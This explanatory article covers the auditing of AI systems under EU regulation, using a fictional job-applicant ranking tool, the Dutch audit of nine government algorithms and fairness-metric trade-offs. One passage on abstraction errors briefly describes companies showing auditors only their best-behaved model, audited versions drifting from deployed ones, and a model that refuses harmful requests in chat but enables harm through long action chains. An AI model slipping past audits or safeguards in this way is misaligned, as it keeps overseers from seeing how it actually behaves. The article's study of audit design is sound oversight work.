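# Auditing AI systems under regulation: what is examined, by which methods and procedures, and with what consequences

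## What an AI audit is, what it is for and which European laws call for one

An AI audit is a structured examination of an artificial intelligence system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria. The auditor gathers evidence and reports a conclusion that others can rely on. Companies commission audits of their own products, journalists and academics have run them without permission, and since 2022 the European Union (EU) has made several kinds compulsory. The field is young, and people who work in it disagree about what the auditor should examine, what counts as passing, and who should choose and pay the auditor.

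A fictional software company sells employers a tool for ranking job applicants. The tool scores each application for a vacancy, and a recruiter reads the twenty with the highest scores. The woman ranked 21st is rejected. She cannot tell whether she had too little experience or whether the tool marks people down for a foreign surname or a two-year career gap. The employer can hardly tell either, because the recruiter never opens the lower-ranked applications. The software company has test results, but it also has a commercial interest in good ones. An audit is one way for someone to find out, on behalf of everyone else, whether the tool marks people down for such things.

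### The parts of an audit

In an audit of this tool, the software company would be the auditee, the organisation whose system or conduct the auditor examines. The report's users, such as an employer deciding whether to buy the tool, a regulator or the lawyer of a rejected applicant, may want different things from it. The audit object is what the auditor examines, which could be the data from which the tool learned, the scoring model alone, the tool as recruiters use it, or the company's procedures for catching errors. The audit criterion is the rule, metric or benchmark that the object has to meet, such as a legal ban on discrimination or a maximum gap between the average scores of men and women. The auditor then needs evidence to reach a conclusion on whether the object meets the criterion.

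*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which contains the rules for auditing very large online platforms, legally defines several of these parts. Audit evidence, for example, is any information that supports the auditor's findings, whether from documents, databases, interviews or tests. Auditors must set out their criteria and planned tests before they start and report any later change, which makes it harder to pick a lenient criterion after seeing the results. Their conclusions need a "reasonable level of assurance", meaning high but not absolute confidence based on sufficient evidence. An auditor who cannot reach that level must explain why.

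*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the literature on auditing whole AI systems, found that over half of the documents specified no explicit role for an auditor and that fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. More than 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals, so the figures are better evidence of how researchers write about audits than of how auditors work. But without an agreed criterion, two honest auditors could examine the same ranking tool and reach opposite conclusions, and an employer with both reports would have no way to choose between them.

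People also use the word "audit" for things that are not quite audits, such as benchmark tests, which run a system on a fixed set of tasks and score the output. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, distinguish tests from audits by the judgement involved. A test shows how a system behaves under particular conditions, while an auditor has to decide whether the evidence is adequate for the claim at issue and state the limits of that decision. In one of their examples, an image classifier must keep a minimum accuracy when noise of a given severity degrades the pictures. A classifier that passes may still fail on pictures taken in fog. Likewise, a test might show that the ranking tool agrees with experienced recruiters on 90% of a sample of applications for office jobs. An auditor would also ask whether the recruiters' choices were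 fair, and whether a sample of office jobs can support any claim about nurses or drivers.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, which means measuring or analysing the properties of a system or organisation, from verification, which means confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power used in training. The audits it proposes for the most advanced AI companies would do both. An auditor of the ranking tool might verify the company's statement that it deleted names from the training data, and then evaluate whether the scores differ by ethnic group anyway.

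An impact assessment is a forecast of whom a system might harm and how, and the organisation responsible for the system usually writes it. The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, requires both assessments and audits. The largest platforms must assess the systemic risks of their services, and an outside auditor then checks, among other things, whether they have done so. The distinction is less clear in practice. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, complain that people use "risk assessment", "conformity assessment", "compliance" and "auditing" almost interchangeably, and that this spreads responsibility across many actors. Yet they treat the platforms' risk assessments as partly a form of internal audit. That seems right when an assessment is based on criteria and evidence, but not when it only lists concerns.

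A certificate is a document attesting that something met a standard on a certain date. An audit may end in one, but a buyer who sees only the certificate learns little about how thorough the examination was. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) note in *Can AI be Auditable?* that a system classed as high-risk under the AI Act must carry the CE mark and have a signed declaration of conformity before it goes on the EU market. For the ranking tool, the company itself will sign that declaration, based on its own examination.

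### Who audits, and at whose request

In an internal audit, the auditee examines itself, ideally through staff who did not build the system. These staff can read the code, question the engineers and have a fault fixed before it affects any applicant. Outsiders have less reason to trust their findings. Verma and colleagues observe that companies rarely share the results of internal audits and that the public does not regard such audits as independent. Brundage and colleagues worry that a developer racing to release a product may press its safety team to narrow a review or sign off early.

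A third-party audit is done by a body that is neither the auditee nor its customer. An employer that tests the ranking tool before buying it is also an outsider, but as a prospective customer it is not a third party. Independence makes an audit more credible, but independent auditors often have less access. Brundage and colleagues favour giving them deep access to confidential material under strict security. Several members of that group work for organisations that carry out such assessments and would gain from more demand. The problem they identify does not depend on that interest, because an outsider who can see only the public product cannot check a claim about how the company trained it.

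Auditees commission many third-party audits voluntarily, while the law requires others. According to Brundage and colleagues, contracts in the market for advanced AI rarely have public terms, and the developer can influence the timing, the scope and what the assessor publishes. A legal requirement removes only part of that influence. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform must undergo an audit, but it still selects the auditing organisation, signs the contract and pays for the work.

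Some auditors examine AI systems without being hired to do so. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a system that scores how likely criminal defendants in the United States are to reoffend, and reported bias against defendants of colour. Verma and colleagues treat this as a model case of why AI needs auditing. Uninvited auditors can publish what they like, but they have to work with whatever data they can obtain. The Digital Services Act improves their position somewhat. Terzis and colleagues describe its "vetted researchers", independent academics who can apply for platform data to study systemic risks and who in effect act as auditors the platform did not choose.

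### What an audit is for

The most obvious purpose of an audit is to prove compliance with the law. Owotogbe and colleagues point out that providers of high-risk systems who breach their obligations under the AI Act can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company therefore has good reason to want a defensible record. Regulators can use the same record, since they cannot inspect every platform themselves. EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal portal, describes the yearly platform audits as an important tool for supervising compliance.

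Other audits look for harms that nobody has noticed yet. Cathy O'Neil's 2016 book *Weapons of Math Destruction* describes a woman with a strong CV who could not find work because a screening database had attached another person's alleged offence to her file. Neither the employers nor the database company gained from the error, but no one had looked for it. Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in Britain and the United States tested advanced AI models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed.

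An audit can also give buyers confidence. Few employers could evaluate a ranking tool themselves, and a shared independent report would spare each of them the attempt. Brundage and colleagues argue that without credible audits, responsible developers are at a disadvantage because they pay for safety work while careless ones make the same claims at lower cost. This is a standard argument about markets in which buyers cannot see quality. It is plausible for AI, but it remains a prediction while AI audits are still rare. The remaining purpose is public criticism, as in ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, which was not meant to reassure.

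An audit's purpose determines most of how it is done. Suppose two people audit the ranking tool. One works for the software company and has to show, before the tool goes on sale, that it complies with the AI Act. The other is a journalist who has heard that the tool marks down women returning from parental leave.

The company's auditor checks the system described in the technical documentation against all the requirements for high-risk systems. The evidence consists mostly of design files, records of the training data and the company's own test results. The auditor has to cover every requirement, because a single gap would disprove the claim that the tool meets them all. The outcome is a signed declaration and a file that an authority may ask to see. The journalist examines the tool as one employer uses it. Her criterion is that applicants who differ only in a career break should receive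 about the same rank, and she tests this by submitting pairs of invented applications. One well-documented failure is enough for an article, but finding none would not give her grounds for calling the tool fair.

Two auditors could both do their work well and publish conclusions that seem to clash. For example, a company can keep its files in order and test for differences between men and women without looking separately at people who return from leave. To interpret either report, readers need to know what the auditor set out to establish.

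### How auditing came to AI

Financial and safety auditing have different origins. "Audit" comes from the Latin for a hearing, and Roman officials used the word for examining accounts that people gave aloud. Modern financial auditing grew out of shareholders' distrust of the managers who ran large companies with their money. In 1844 the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited financial statements, and professional bodies that certified accountants followed soon after. Safety auditing goes back to the dangerous workplaces of the same century, where unions pressed for some check on employers. A safety auditor uses checklists, interviews and site visits to compare what a business does with its own policies and with the law. Both kinds of audit rely on the auditee's cooperation. Safety auditing has also shown that audits can become box-ticking, which is harmful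 if it leads managers to believe that an unsafe site is safe.

Discrimination testing began outside the organizations being tested. Since the 1950s social scientists have sent matched applicants, real or invented, to employers and landlords, varying one characteristic, such as race. The method depends on the employers and landlords not knowing that they are being tested. In the best-known study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés. Those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than similar ones with Black-sounding names.

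Christian Sandvig and colleagues applied this approach to software in *Auditing Algorithms* (2014), and a large academic literature followed. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru (2018), for instance, showed that commercial systems for recognising gender in photographs were far less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Legislators then took up the idea. In 2021 New York City passed a law that bars employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The EU adopted the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act in 2022, and the AI Act came into force in August 2024.

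Terzis and colleagues describe AI auditing as a research project that became a regulatory mandate, and this worries them. They expect traditional auditing firms to take most of the work and displace researchers' methods with their own standard routines. The platform rules partly support this concern, since terms such as "audit risk" and "materiality threshold" (the size of error that would change a conclusion) come from accounting. The European Commission allows experiments on algorithms, and auditors must always test a platform's internal controls. But they have to test whether the platform actually meets an obligation only when they have reasonable doubts or think a test necessary. Otherwise, they may analyse the information they receive.

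### Where EU law requires an audit

EU law divides the duty to audit AI among three acts, and none of them covers everything the public might call an AI audit. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to undergo a yearly audit of their compliance with their obligations under the Act and with any commitments they have made under its codes of conduct.

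The Digital Markets Act, which deals with the market power of the biggest technology companies, has a narrower provision. A company that the Commission designates as a "gatekeeper" has six months to submit an independently audited description of how it profiles consumers (European Commission, *Template relating to the audited description of consumer profiling techniques*, 2023). The auditor checks the description and does not have to judge whether the profiling is harmful. The Commission forwards the description to the European Data Protection Board under Article 15 of the Act, and the gatekeeper publishes an overview. IEU Monitoring (2025) listed seven gatekeepers with such reports, including Alphabet and Booking, and stated that each must update its report at least annually. Six of them filed updates in March 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU scrutinises Amazon, Apple, Meta under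 stricter Digital Markets Act rules*.

The ranking tool falls under the EU AI Act, whose Annex III lists filtering job applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk uses. The tool may still be high-risk if a recruiter makes the final decision. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, the Commission's draft guidelines take into account whether the system's output heavily influences which candidates advance. The output of a tool that decides which twenty applications anyone reads surely does.

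High-risk systems must pass a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the requirements of the EU AI Act. Under Article 43, the provider of a hiring tool assesses its own system without a notified body, an authorised third party, and the same applies to most other uses in Annex III. Verma and colleagues, by contrast, write as if notified bodies evaluate hiring systems. Notified bodies do have a role in some biometric systems and in products, such as medical devices, whose own safety laws call for one.

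Even the self-assessment is not yet required. An amendment in force since July 2026 moved the start date for hiring tools from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists late technical standards and slow preparation by member states among the reasons for amending the Act.

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to evaluate them. The AI Office, which supervises such models for the Commission, may also evaluate them, and the Commission may appoint independent experts to do this on its behalf. The Act sets no yearly schedule for using these powers.

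| Provision | Auditee | Auditor | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Very large online platforms and search engines | Independent organisation that the platform selects and pays | At least once a year |
| Digital Markets Act, Article 15 | Gatekeepers, for their description of consumer profiling | Independent auditor | Within six months of designation, then at least once a year |
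| AI Act, Article 43 (conformity assessment) | Providers of high-risk systems | The provider itself for hiring tools and most other Annex III uses; a notified body for some biometric systems and products | Before sale or first use, and again after a substantial modification |
| AI Act, Articles 55 and 92 (general-purpose models) | Providers of models with systemic risk | The provider; also the AI Office or independent experts whom the Commission appoints | No fixed interval for outside evaluation |

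## What is examined, from training data to the whole company

When a software company orders an audit of its tool for ranking job applicants, the auditor might examine the training data, the scoring model, the tool in use, the company's procedures, the decision to rank applicants by software, or the company as a whole. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, count the unclear choice of object among the three main challenges of AI auditing. They advise choosing an object with a clear link to the risks of using the system. This is sensible, but a hiring tool carries several risks, which appear in different places.

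### The decision to use AI

An auditor of this decision asks what problem the employer wanted to solve, which other solutions it considered and whether the benefit justifies the risk to applicants. An employer that gets forty applications per vacancy may not need a ranking tool, because a recruiter could read them in a day, but one that gets four thousand has a stronger reason to use it. If the auditor finds that the purpose itself is unlawful, nobody needs to measure how well the tool works. However, the file on the decision contains no information about how the tool will score a particular woman.

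Few audits start early enough to influence the decision to build or buy a system. Galdon Clavell (2024), in *Checklist for AI Auditing*, acknowledges that an audit starts from an existing system and so does not prompt anyone to ask whether it should exist. Her checklist does require the auditor to look for evidence that someone compared the AI system with other options, but by then the company has built the tool and the employer has probably paid for it.

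Doing without an algorithm also has drawbacks. The Dutch benefits office used a model to select applications for manual checks until July 2020, when it stopped because the model did not comply with data protection law. The Dutch data protection authority had found the model's use of nationality discriminatory. The national audit office, the Algemene Rekenkamer, noted in *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022) that the benefits office needs more people to check applications without the model. This does not excuse a discriminatory model, but an auditor reviewing a decision about whether to use an algorithm should examine the alternative as carefully as the algorithm.

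### Training data

The ranking tool might have learned from ten years of applications and the recruiters' decisions on them. An auditor of this data checks where the records came from, whether they include enough people from each relevant group, and whether any variable is a proxy for a protected characteristic. The audit could reveal that the records contain hardly anyone who returned from parental leave. It could also reveal that recruiters rejected such people out of prejudice, so the tool learned to treat rejecting them as correct.

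Even accurate records can skew an algorithm's predictions. In an example from the Algemene Rekenkamer, investigators pursued one kind of benefit fraud, secretly living with a partner, more intensively than other kinds. An algorithm trained on their files would predict this fraud better because it occurs more often in the files. If women committed most of it, officials who followed the algorithm would check women more often and might then find more violations among them.

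Stand-in variables are harder to judge. In 2020 researchers warned the Dutch justice ministry that Oxrec, a risk assessment algorithm at the probation service, used postcodes and could indirectly lead to ethnic profiling. According to DutchNews.nl (2026), officials responded that the scientific evidence at the time supported treating neighbourhood and income as relevant. An auditor can find such a variable in the data, but someone still has to decide whether its predictive value justifies using it.

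Auditors also cannot tell from the data alone what a model will do. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, note that a biased dataset can sometimes help a model recognise bias and, with human feedback, avoid it. The Dutch police collected nationality data for a crime-forecasting system but left it out of the calculations. They held more personal data than they needed, but the nationality data could not skew the forecasts. Conversely, a balanced set of old applications would not prove that the ranking tool treats career gaps fairly.

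### The model

An auditor who examines only the scoring model gives it test applications and studies the scores. If two applications differ only in a career gap and the one with the gap scores eight points lower, the auditor has direct evidence that the model penalizes the gap, which the training data could only suggest. The same method shows whether the model makes more mistakes for some groups or fails on CVs with unusual layouts.

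Large language models generate text for many purposes, and they are harder to examine in isolation because the auditor does not know what people will use them for. Mökander and colleagues propose examining at least four properties: performance on many tasks, robustness to unexpected input, resistance to attempts to extract training data, and truthfulness. For truthfulness, they mention TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions from 38 fields, but warn that a model that scores well on it may not be truthful in a specialised field. They also doubt that a model audit can reveal much about unjust discrimination, since what counts as unjust depends on context and jurisdiction. This objection is weaker for the ranking tool's model, which has only one use.

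Still, a model audit can miss the effects of how the scores are used. Suppose women score one point lower than men on average, on a scale of 100. The gap looks negligible in the model alone, but if forty applicants score between 80 and 82 and the recruiter reads twenty applications, it may decide who is considered.

### The system in use

To catch this, an auditor has to follow an application from its arrival to the hiring decision. Galdon Clavell's checklist tries to cover a system in its setting in this way. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, commissioned the checklist from her as an outside expert. The Spanish authority initiated the project behind it, *AI Auditing*, whose views are not necessarily the Board's.

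The audit starts with a model card, a document that records the system's purpose, training data, decision variables and known effects on different groups. The auditor then maps the model, the system and the process separately. For the ranking tool, the model computes the scores, the system includes the screen on which recruiters see them, and the process covers everything that happens to an application. Next, the auditor looks for bias at eight transitions, from the world to the data, through samples and variables to predictions, and from decisions back to the world. When predictions become decisions, a recruiter might trust the ranking too much, which is known as automation bias. Decisions can also bias later data, because the people rejected today will be missing from the staff records that might train the next version.

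Galdon Clavell accepts that an inspector may not have time to examine every transition. The inspector must at least define the protected groups, test the system's output, examine the training data and apply statistical measures of fairness. For high-risk systems, she also recommends collecting data independently once the system is running, for example through interviews or invented profiles. This can expose unfair variables that emerge only in real use, and it helps check whether the company gave the auditor complete information.

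The checklist is broad, but many of its questions are about whether a document or procedure exists. A company could answer yes to most of them while its recruiters ignore the documents. To pass, a system has to address impact, proportionality, participation and recourse, but the checklist does not specify how well.

Auditors also learn little about one setting by auditing another. An employer whose recruiters read a hundred applications uses the same model in a different process. The Algemene Rekenkamer traced in detail the process for handling COVID-19 grants to Dutch businesses. The agency approved low-risk applications automatically and paid within five days. Officials examined the high-risk ones, with advice from the algorithm on what to look for, and only an official could reject an application. Businesses that had misused the scheme before always went to manual review and waited longer.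 An auditor who measured only the risk model's accuracy would not have learned about these delays or how much officials relied on the advice.

### The provider's management process

Other auditors examine how the software company operates rather than the tool itself. They ask who decides that a new version is ready, whether anyone repeats the bias tests after an update, and what happens when an applicant complains. They read policies and minutes, interview staff and check whether employees follow the procedures.

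ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, makes this kind of audit possible across industries. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to govern its use or development of AI. The organisation has to assess risks and possible impacts, keep records, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. A certificate shows that an auditor found such a system in place, but not that a product behaves well, because the standard sets no maximum for, say, the gap between men's and women's scores. The software company could meet every requirement and still sell a tool that marks people down for parental leave, provided it had assessed the risk and documented its reasons for accepting it.

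The rationale Faveri and colleagues give for auditing management instead of behaviour is that AI systems differ so much between industries and uses that common technical or performance standards may be impractical. A management audit can also find causes of problems that no test of the product would reveal, such as nobody at the company being responsible for acting on test results.

Mökander and colleagues offer some evidence that management matters. After Buolamwini and Gebru published the error rates of commercial gender classifiers, all the providers quickly improved their products. Mökander and colleagues infer that poor risk management had caused the problem, since the companies were evidently able to fix it. The inference is reasonable, but it took an outside test of the products' behaviour to expose the fault, and an auditor who read the companies' procedures might well have missed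 it.

### Three linked audits for language models

Mökander and colleagues conclude that language models need audits at three layers. A governance audit examines the organisation that develops the model, a model audit examines the model before release, and an application audit examines each product built on it. The layers matter for the ranking tool if the software company built it on a larger developer's language model instead of training its own.

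In the governance audit, an auditor reviews the developer's quality management, documents how it built the model, and maps who is responsible for what. This requires access to staff, facilities and internal documents. The model auditor needs access to the model and its training data, but not to the developer's internal processes. The application auditor first checks that the tool's purpose is lawful and fits the developer's intended uses for the model, then assesses the tool's effect on people, before launch and continuously afterwards. Black-box access, in which the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs, is often enough to assess these effects.

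Each audit produces information that the others need. Suppose the governance audit records that the developer does not intend its model to rank people without further testing, and the model audit shows weaker performance on texts by non-native writers. The application auditor would then check whether the software company ran the extra tests and dealt with the weakness. After launch, the tool's logs might show that applicants with foreign degrees rarely reach the top twenty. The developer should use this to revise the model and its model card, and the next governance audit would check whether the developer has a working procedure for handling such feedback.

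This is a good answer to the problem of no single company seeing everything, but it depends on several companies passing on unwelcome findings. Mökander and colleagues concede that the scheme works only if those responsible want good governance or have incentives to pursue it. They leave open who should do the auditing. They also omit governance audits of companies that build on other people's models, because there are too many such companies, so the software company's own management would not be examined.

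Their priorities are also debatable. They would make governance and model audits compulsory for all developers of language models but use application audits more selectively, even though they say application audits are the best way to find discrimination. A regulator could select hiring tools for application audits, but products that nobody selects would get only the compulsory audits, which cover the layers furthest from the people affected.

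### The company as a whole

Brundage and colleagues argue that even careful audits of models and products can mislead through "abstraction error", which means reaching a wrong conclusion by judging the whole from only a part or a simplified version of it. This can happen even if the audit is entirely correct about the part. They describe four ways this happens at companies that develop the most advanced AI.

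One is "portfolio blindness". Such a company runs many models at once, including internal research models and variants for particular customers, and an auditor may examine only the best-behaved product. The second is "configuration drift", in which the audited version stops matching the one in use because someone has relaxed a filter or connected a new tool. The third is that safe components do not always make a safe system. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still enable harm when software lets it carry out long chains of actions. The last is a mismatch in security. A company may protect its public service well but store the model's parameters carelessly, and a thief could then run the model without the safeguards.

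The same errors could occur on a smaller scale in an audit of the ranking tool. The auditor might approve the standard version while a large customer uses one with an added filter for career gaps, or approve a version that the company changes a week later.

Brundage and colleagues therefore want the company to be the most important level of analysis. Lead auditors would combine evidence on models and systems, computing hardware, and governance. They would include hardware partly because a company that cannot account for its computing power may be running something the auditors do not know about, or may not understand its own activities. Evidence about governance, such as who wrote a safety document and under what incentives, helps auditors decide how far to trust the other evidence. Auditors would still examine single components, but would relate their conclusions to the whole company.

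Such audits would take considerable work. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", the lowest of which involves weeks or a few months of work on one system. The second takes months at least and the third several years. Brundage and colleagues consider the third and fourth infeasible for now. A developer with billions in revenue could manage this work more easily than the maker of a ranking tool, for whom the proposal was not designed.

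A verdict on a whole company is also vague. Faveri and colleagues ask whether an audit object should pass at 50%, 80% or 81% of some expectation, and the question is harder to answer for larger objects. If the software company has excellent security, competent managers and one biased product, there is no obvious way to combine these findings into one verdict. Brundage and colleagues themselves call for research into a standard framework for combining such evidence.

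Auditors may also examine a company's processes instead of how well its systems perform. Brundage and colleagues warn that it is easy to audit "what is most legible rather than what is most risk-relevant". They use this as an argument against narrow audits, but policies and organisation charts are among the most legible things a company has, and an auditor with a whole company to cover may spend much of the time on them. Readers of the resulting report could then make the opposite of an abstraction error, wrongly applying a favourable judgement of the whole company to each of its products.

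The argument about abstraction errors shows that an auditor should state exactly which part they examined and what else would have to be true for the conclusion to hold more widely, but not that every audit should cover the whole company. The woman ranked 21st would learn more from an audit of the tool in use, while a government worried about the theft of a powerful model would need to look well beyond the product.

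### The Dutch audit of nine government algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) has tried to examine several of these objects at once. Its *Understanding algorithms* (2021) presented a framework for auditing government algorithms, and in 2022 the Court applied the framework to nine of them. It chose algorithms that were in use, had a large impact on people or businesses and seemed likely to have problems, so the results cannot be generalised to the whole government, as the Court points out.

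The framework has five perspectives: governance and accountability, model and data, privacy, IT controls, and ethics, which applies across the other four. It contains more than fifty questions, including whether the organisation has defined the algorithm's purpose, whether the data contains undesirable bias and whether employees lose their access rights when they leave. The Court based the framework on existing laws and standards, including ISO/IEC 27002 on information security.

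The organisation had to explain and document how it limited each risk. At least two auditors then rated each control as effective, partly effective or ineffective. An ineffective control meant a high remaining risk, unless the context or other safeguards reduced it. The organisation could respond and supply more documents before the ratings became final. An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on one or more of the main elements.

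| Algorithm's task | Organisation | Met the criteria? | Main shortcomings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess medical fitness to drive | Driving licence authority (CBR) | Yes | |
| Match traffic fines to names and addresses | Central Judicial Collection Agency | Yes | |
| Alert municipalities to welfare payments that need checking | Inlichtingenbureau | Yes | |
| Assess housing benefit applications | Benefits department of the tax administration | No | IT controls |
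| Assess state pension applications | Social Insurance Bank | No | IT controls |
| Assess applications for COVID-19 business grants | Netherlands Enterprise Agency | No | IT controls |
| Forecast where and when crime is likely | Police | No | No bias checks, no privacy impact assessment, weak IT controls |
| Search whether a foreign national is already registered | Directorate-General for Migration | No | Poor agreements with the supplier, weak IT controls |
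| Judge the quality of passport photographs | National Office for Identity Data | No | Poor agreements with the supplier, unknown variables, no privacy impact assessment |

Three of the nine algorithms examined in the Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) passed, all of them technically simple. The organisations using the other six did not know whether only the right employees could access the data and access or change the algorithm. This was the main reason the housing benefit, pension and grant algorithms failed. The weakness is serious because an unauthorised change could affect thousands of decisions, but testing the algorithms' output might never have revealed the weakness.

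The National Office for Identity Data had outsourced the development and management of the passport photograph algorithm without clear agreements, and could not check whether it still worked as intended. If the algorithm had rejected photographs of people of some nationalities more often, the office could not have known. An employer that buys the ranking tool without a right to test it would be in the same position.

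The verdicts concern the algorithms' controls more than their behaviour. The Court judged the controls from documents, interviews and observation during the interviews. It found that most organisations did not check for bias and so could not rule out that some algorithms disadvantaged certain groups, but it did not establish whether any did. A citizen could easily misread the headline figure, because an algorithm could fail without having treated people unfairly, or pass without anyone having compared its results across groups.

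The state secretary for digitalisation responded by asking the ministries' information and privacy officers whether the six algorithms could stay in use. Based on these answers from within the audited government, she considered the risks sufficiently under control for the time being, while the organisations worked on the shortcomings. Some of the organisations rejected some or all of the findings, and the Court called the replies of the police and the migration directorate worrying.

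The audit influenced policy. In later answers to parliament, the government announced a framework for using algorithms, which would draw on the Court's criteria. A motion in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, cited the poor access controls at six of the nine.

Two years later the Court surveyed the government's use of AI. It counted 433 systems that the government was using or had tested, of which only 5% were in the official register of algorithms, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). DutchNews.nl reports that about half of all 433 systems had no proper risk assessment, while NL Times' *Government organizations use at least 120 AI systems* (2024) applies that figure only to the 120 in regular use.

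## How pass marks are set

An auditor who has decided which part of the ranking tool to examine still needs a pass mark, and laws rarely specify one as a number. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The Digital Services Act bans advertising based on profiling when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. It is unclear whether a platform that guesses correctly nine times out of ten has that certainty. Someone has to turn these phrases into numbers, and their choice can determine an audit's result in advance.

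### From a legal phrase to a number

To turn "appropriate accuracy" into a pass mark for the ranking tool, someone has to choose a property that an auditor can measure, a metric for it and a threshold. The property might be agreement with experienced recruiters, measured as the share of the tool's top twenty candidates that those recruiters would also have picked, with a threshold of 90%. Each of these choices is open to dispute, and the same tool might fail if the property were performance in the job a year later.

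Under the AI Act, the provider of a hiring tool makes most of these decisions. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which requires yearly bias audits of such tools, gives companies less choice of metric but sets no threshold.

| Step | AI Act: accuracy of a hiring tool | Local Law 144: bias of a hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Legal phrase | EU legislators: "appropriate level of accuracy" | City council: "disparate impact" |
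| Property | The provider, unless it follows a harmonised standard | City council: unequal outcomes by sex, race and ethnicity |
| Metric | The provider, which must declare it in the instructions for use | City department: the impact ratio |
| Threshold | The provider, which must declare the level reached | Nobody |

Legislators have the authority to decide how much error the public should tolerate, but they cannot foresee every kind of system. Standards bodies know more about the technology but have a weaker mandate to weigh discrimination against cost. An auditor can adapt the threshold to the case, but another auditor may choose a different one. The auditee knows the system best but gains most from a lenient threshold. The same conflict of interest affects the benchmarks that large platforms set for their own audits.

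Faveri and colleagues see some merit in laws that require an assessment without prescribing its content, because companies then have to do one but keep some flexibility. They also point out that there are countless tests for bias and no agreement on which test suits which system, and they want policymakers, industry and civil society to work out thresholds together. Verma and colleagues find a similar lack of standard metrics for dataset quality. Flexibility is useful while nobody knows the right threshold, but much less useful if a company can try six metrics and report the one it passes.

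### Whether the metric measures the right thing

Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is how well a measurement captures the concept it is meant to represent. A reading test with very small print has low construct validity, because it partly measures eyesight. Even if the scores are perfectly repeatable, the examiner may learn little from them about reading ability.

Hiring law is meant, roughly, to give people a fair chance based on their ability to do the job. Nobody can measure that directly. Agreement with recruiters is easier to measure, but a tool can score well on it by copying their prejudices. An auditor who doubts a metric can compare it with independent evidence, such as how well the people hired later performed. The auditor can also ask whether the harm in question could get worse while the metric stayed the same, in which case a pass means little.

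### One tool, three verdicts

People who agree that the tool should be "fair" can still choose metrics that give opposite results. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for similar jobs, and 50 of the applicants in group A and 20 in group B are qualified. In both groups, the tool selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
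|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified and selected | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified and selected | 5 | 8 |
| Total selected, out of 100 | 45 | 24 |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 89% | 67% |

An auditor who requires equal error rates passes the tool, because qualified people have the same chance of selection in both groups, and so do unqualified people. An auditor who uses the impact ratio divides group B's selection rate by group A's and gets 24/45, or 0.53. The tool fails this test because the ratio is well below the 0.8 that American employers and regulators have long used as a rule of thumb. A third auditor requires the share of selected people who are qualified to be the same in both groups. The tool fails this test too, because the share is 89% in group A and only 67% in group B.

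The conflict comes from a difference in base rates, meaning the share of each group that is qualified. None of these auditors has made a mistake, and better engineering would not easily remove the conflict. The odds that a selected person is qualified equal the odds in the applicant pool multiplied by the tool's selectivity, which here is 80% divided by 10%, or 8. In group A, the odds are 1 to 1 in the pool and 8 to 1 among those selected. In group B, they are 1 to 4 in the pool and 2 to 1 among those selected. If the tool has the same error rates in both groups and selects some unqualified people, the odds among those selected will differ between the groups whenever the odds in the pool do. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published an equivalent relation in 2017, during the dispute over COMPAS.

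*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores. It considers three conditions: scores are calibrated in each group, so that 70% of the people who score 0.7 are qualified; qualified people have the same average score in both groups; and unqualified people have the same average score in both groups. All three hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect.

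The proof can be worked through with groups A and B. Calibration implies that the scores in each group add up to the number of qualified people in it, which is 50 in group A and 20 in group B. The other two conditions require unqualified people to have the same average score, *x*, in both groups, and qualified people to have the same average score, *y*, in both groups. This gives 50*x* + 50*y* = 50 for group A and 80*x* + 20*y* = 20 for group B. The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, so every unqualified person must score zero and every qualified person must score one, which no real hiring tool achieves.

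The theorem has limits. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows that a system can have both calibrated scores and equal error rates in the decisions made from those scores. Its procedure removed the imbalance in error rates from COMPAS's classifications while keeping the scores calibrated. The ranking tool would still fail the third auditor's test, which examines the people selected and not their scores. The conditions are also easier to meet together when base rates are close and the thresholds allow some difference between groups. With the same error rates, the tool would meet the 0.8 mark if at least 38 of the 100 applicants in group B were qualified.

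### What the choice means for applicants and employers

A qualified woman in group B has most reason to care about error rates, because they determine her chance of selection. An employer paying for interviews cares about the share of selected people who can do the job. People who think group B has had too few chances to become qualified will look at how many of its members are selected.

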